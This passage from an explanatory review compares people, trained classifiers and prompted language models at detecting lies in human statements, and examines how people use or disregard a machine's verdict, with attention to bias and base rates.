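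The material also differs, as more than 40% of the reports in the meta-analysis are about fake reviews, while most of the human evidence comes from psychology experiments. Loconte and colleagues' model predicts an accuracy of 62.0% for classifiers tested on data from offline experiments, compared with 80.5% for online experiments. The offline studies are probably the closest match to the human ones. The 95% confidence interval for their predicted accuracy is wide, from about 45% to 76%, and includes the human average.

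People who rely on intuition detect lies with 54% accuracy, while people who have learned to apply a scoring method reach around 70%. Compared with the second group, the classifiers' main advantages are speed and cost.

### People and machines on the same statements

A few studies avoid most of these problems by giving people and software the same statements. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people to write about something they planned to do the following weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement about an activity they did not intend to do, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed it. The false activity was one that another participant had really planned, so the classifier could not learn that certain activities were usually made up.

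After removing poor-quality answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements. They trained BERT, an open language model from Google, on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had judged every statement. BERT was right 66.9% of the time. A separate group of 510 people each judged one statement, knowing that half the statements were lies, and earned 50 pence for a correct answer. They were right 46.5% of the time, slightly below chance, though the difference could easily be luck.

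The classifier was 20 points more accurate than people, partly because it labeled far more statements as lies. It caught 81% of the lies but accepted only 53% of the truths. The published percentages imply that people caught about 16% of the lies and accepted about 77% of the truths. They accused only 19% of the writers, although they knew that half the statements were lies. An accusation could also cost the writer a bonus, which may have discouraged people from accusing writers they doubted.

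The comparison still wasn't quite equal. The classifier was trained on more than 1,200 labelled statements, whereas each person saw one statement and got no feedback. Writers also always produced their false statements second. If people write differently when they are tired of a task or hoping for a bonus, the classifier could have detected those differences instead of the lying.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Untrained people were right 54.7% of the time. Experts did only slightly better, at 59.4%, although they had studied Reality Monitoring, a method that looks for the sensory and contextual details people tend to include when they describe real experiences. A classifier that used features from psychological theory reached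 69.4%, and one that found its own features in the data reached 77.3%.

Classifiers failed in *To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023), a study named after a 1950s American television game show. In each game, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a champion swimmer. The host read a sworn statement of facts about that person, and four judges questioned all three contestants before voting. Only the impostors were allowed to lie, but all three earned money when judges guessed wrong, so even the real person had a reason to be evasive.

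Hazra and Majumder transcribed 150 games and gave the text to several kinds of software:

| Judge | Correct (guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Television judges | 41.3% |
| GPT-4, best set-up | 39.3% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt with two examples | 34.7% |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 32.0% |
| Three trained classifiers | 34.0 to 35.3% |

The trained classifiers were hardly better than guessing. They were trained on only 149 games each time, and every game was about a different person and profession, so wording that gave away one impostor might never appear again.

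In its best set-up, GPT-4 first labelled each answer for contradictions with the sworn statement, ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths, then used these labels to choose a contestant. Hazra and Majumder call the result comparable with human performance. But GPT-4 was right in only 59 of 150 games (39.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 47%, which is consistent with both guessing and matching the judges. This was also the best of many set-ups tried on the same games, so some of its advantage over guessing is probably luck.

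The television judges had more information than GPT-4 because they could ask the questions and could see and hear the contestants. They recognised one man by his Southern accent, and looked for a suntan when they had to find a swimmer. Such clues help identify a person but don't show whether that person is lying, so the judges' score only partly measures lie detection.

Hazra and Majumder also argue that GPT-4 noticed things people missed, because it did well in games where most of the judges were wrong. All the judges were fooled in ten of the 59 games it got right. But the judges were wrong 59% of the time overall, so a program that picked contestants at random would also get most of its correct answers in games where several judges had failed. To show that GPT-4 complements people, they would need to compare those 59 games with the other 91.

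Results from human games of Mafia are harder to use. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2015 classifier for the game with an accuracy of 70.3%. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of mafia in the data, because in a game with two mafia members among ten players, calling everyone a villager would be right 80% of the time. Kao and colleagues' test on human transcripts had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether machines detect deception better than people do.

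### General models that are only prompted

A prompted model needs no labelled examples, so anyone with access to a chatbot can use it as a lie detector. The largest set of tests is in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025). In 12 studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people in recordings were lying or telling the truth. The studies varied the topic and length of the recordings, the share of lies, whether the model received video or only sound, and the persona it was told to adopt.

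*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, mentions more than 19,000 "AI participants". These were all the same model with different instructions, so they shouldn't count as 19,000 independent judges. If the model misreads a nervous speaker, it may well make the same mistake under every set of instructions.

In one of the studies, the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. The first figure alone would suggest an excellent lie detector. The second shows that the model called almost everyone a liar. Its balanced accuracy, meaning the average of the two rates, is

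(85.8% + 19.5%) / 2 ≈ 53%

which is about the same as people achieve. If the two rates stayed constant, the model's overall accuracy would depend almost entirely on how many people were lying:

| Share of statements that are lies | Overall accuracy | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 25% | 36% | 26% |
| 50% | 53% | 52% |
| 90% | 79% | 91% |

The last column is never more than two points above the first, so an accusation by this model provides almost no information. If 5% of people are lying, about 5% of the people it accuses are lying. The last column rises to 79% in the last row only because the base rate rises.

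The model was about as good as the average person at telling lies from truths. Its two rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.21, compared with 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's review. But the model was very strongly biased towards judging statements to be lies, whereas people tend to believe them.

The same model had the opposite bias when people talked about their feelings towards friends. Markowitz and Levine report that it called 71.7% of those statements true and was 57.7% accurate, its best result. If half of the statements were lies, it caught about 36% of the lies and accepted about 79% of the truths. In interrogations about cheating, it called more than three quarters of the people liars. It may treat being questioned about cheating as incriminating, whatever the person answers.

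Accuracy was lowest, at 15.9%, on a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. The share of liars in this test was realistic rather than set at half. A strong lie bias would be enough to produce a score this far below chance, so the score doesn't show that the model had the signs of lying backwards. A judge with the rates in the earlier example would be right only 19.5% of the time if every interviewee were honest. Whatever the cause, a judge this inaccurate would be useless to an employer or the police.

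Other models have had the opposite bias. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reviews earlier work by Markowitz and Hancock (2024), who found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard were about as accurate as people but called almost every statement true, even with a prompt meant to make them suspicious. Results from one model may not hold for another, so the Gemini studies don't show that AI in general is biased towards accusing people.

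In a more impressive result from the review, Miah and colleagues (2025) found that language models such as GPT-4o were nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The labels for the trial statements are partly inferred from case outcomes, so a model that can predict verdicts would score well. The trials were also public, so the models' training data might include reports of some of them.

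The new experiment in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* comes closest to repeating the Gemini studies with current models. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged 700 written statements from five published datasets. The datasets cover denials of cheating, opinions about friends, trials, hotel reviews and complete interviews.

Markowitz and Levine tested whether a model would detect lies better if it could consult research on deception. They collected 50 works on seven theories of deception, asking the theorists to choose the most important ones where possible. Before judging a statement, the model received passages from works on one of the theories. Each of the four models judged every statement with and without these passages for each theory, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

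Reading the passages did not improve the models' accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. But the choice of theory strongly affected their bias. The models called 88.1% of statements true when given passages on truth-default theory, but only 32.2% when given passages on the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details someone could check. Their answers shifted to match the general attitude of the passages, but they got no better at telling lies from truths, much as happens when human judges become suspicious.

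If half of the statements were lies, the models with passages caught an average of about 47.5% of the lies and accepted about 61.5% of the truths, almost exactly the human rates in Bond and DePaulo's review. The match is partly a coincidence, because the models' figures average over theories that shifted their judgments in opposite directions. But it shows that the models gained little from having read far more text than any person could.

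These results don't establish what the best current models can do. The published averages combine the two newer models with two much older ones, and Markowitz and Levine report that results differed between models, so one of them could have scored noticeably above 54.5%. All four developers had stronger models by the time the paper appeared. The models also couldn't check facts or ask questions. A stronger model might do much better if it could check a story against records, even if it were no better at reading weak cues.

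### What people do with a machine's verdict

Even an accurate lie detector is of limited use if people ignore it, as they often ignored the warnings about manipulative chatbots. Judging people adds a complication, because acting on the verdict means accusing somebody.

von Schenk and colleagues tested this with the classifier that was 66.9% accurate on statements about weekend plans. Besides the 510 people who judged without it, another 510 always saw its verdict, and a third group of 510 could buy the verdict for 5 pence. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Half of the 510 statements in each row were lies.

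| Judge | Correct accusations | False accusations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| People who always saw the verdict | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Classifier alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

Showing everyone the classifier's verdict worked fairly well. People made 54 more correct accusations and only three more false ones. They were still ten points less accurate than the classifier, mainly because they often ignored its verdict when it labeled a statement a lie, accusing the writer in only 40% of those cases. When it labeled a statement true, 87% agreed.

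Only 31% of people who could buy a verdict did so, and those who did usually followed it. They accused the writer 85% of the time when the verdict was "lie" and 6% of the time when it was "true". These buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, the researchers took requests for the verdict but never delivered it. People who had asked for it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who hadn't asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

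von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who wouldn't have asked for a verdict also ignore it when they get one. They didn't test this directly, but the numbers fit well. Suppose 31% of people behave like the buyers, and the other 69% accuse about 20% of writers whatever the classifier says. Then accusation rates should be about 40% after a "lie" verdict and 15% after a "true" one. Among people who always saw the verdict, the rates were 40% and 13%.

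People were more likely to buy the verdict if they thought the classifier was better than an average person or themselves. The guilt they expected to feel about a false accusation made no clear difference. This suggests that people bought the verdict more to improve their judgment than to shift blame, although a question at the end of an online experiment is a weak test of guilt.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to accept an AI's verdict on whether a statement was true if they also knew how accurate the system was and how confident it was about each statement. They analysed results from 373 people, who each judged ten accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. The lies were embedded in otherwise true stories. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy, which was 54% for one group and 89% for the other.

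Participants saw the AI's verdict on each statement, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own rating on the same scale. When the AI classified a statement as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it classified a statement as true, their ratings were on average 5.3 points closer to "lie". Participants' ratings stayed closer to those of the more accurate AI. Surprisingly, they differed more from the AI's when it was more confident, especially for statements it classified as lies.

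The paper's title describes this as rejecting confident accusations. But the measure would produce much the same pattern if people just averaged the AI's opinion with their own. Suppose a participant gives the AI's score a weight *w*:

final rating = *w* × AI's score + (1 − *w*) × own score

The distance between the final rating and the AI's score is then

final rating − AI's score = (1 − *w*) × (own score − AI's score)

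The distance between the final rating and the AI's score grows as the AI's score gets further from the participant's own. Suppose the participant's own score is +10 and *w* is 0.5. If the AI gives a hesitant −5, the final rating is +2.5, which is 7.5 points from the AI's score. If the AI gives a confident −45, the final rating is −17.5, which is 27.5 points from the AI's score. The measure therefore shows more disagreement with the confident accusation, even though the participant accepted that one and rejected the hesitant one.

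The same formula could explain why people departed further from accusations than from "true" verdicts. If most people's own scores lean towards "true", those scores start out further from a "lie" verdict. So the experiment shows that people rated the speakers as more truthful than the AI did, which agrees with truth-default theory, but it doesn't show that the AI's confidence makes people less willing to accept its verdicts. A better test would count how often participants' final scores fell on the AI's side of the scale at each level of confidence.

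Loconte, Monaro and colleagues also compared participants' ratings with the facts. With the more accurate AI, participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.76, while the AI's own scores had an AUC of 0.90. With the less accurate AI, the AUC was 0.57 for participants and 0.54 for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that human involvement either worsened the machine's performance or had no effect.

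Participants with the good AI did much better than those with the poor one. The experiment had no group without an AI, but the group with the poor AI is a reasonable substitute because its AUC of 0.57 is the same as that of unaided people in Bond and DePaulo's review. Both experiments therefore suggest that accurate advice improves people's judgments, and that people would do better still if they followed it more often.

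Loconte, Monaro and colleagues describe an older, less encouraging experiment in which Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) let people overrule a classifier that was 69% accurate by itself, or adjust its verdict within limits. Accuracy fell to chance, apparently because people's changes cancelled out everything the classifier had contributed.

One reason may be overconfidence. In the experiment with the fictitious AI, participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34). However, they were paid £1.80 however well they did, and nobody was harmed by a false accusation. People with more at stake might take the advice more seriously, or they might be even more reluctant to accuse.

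Following the machine more closely would have improved accuracy in these experiments, where half of the statements were lies. But the classifier for weekend plans wrongly flags 47% of true statements. If only 5% of statements were lies and its error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the statements it flagged would be lies. The buyers who trusted it almost completely would then mostly accuse honest people, and the people who ignored it would do less harm.
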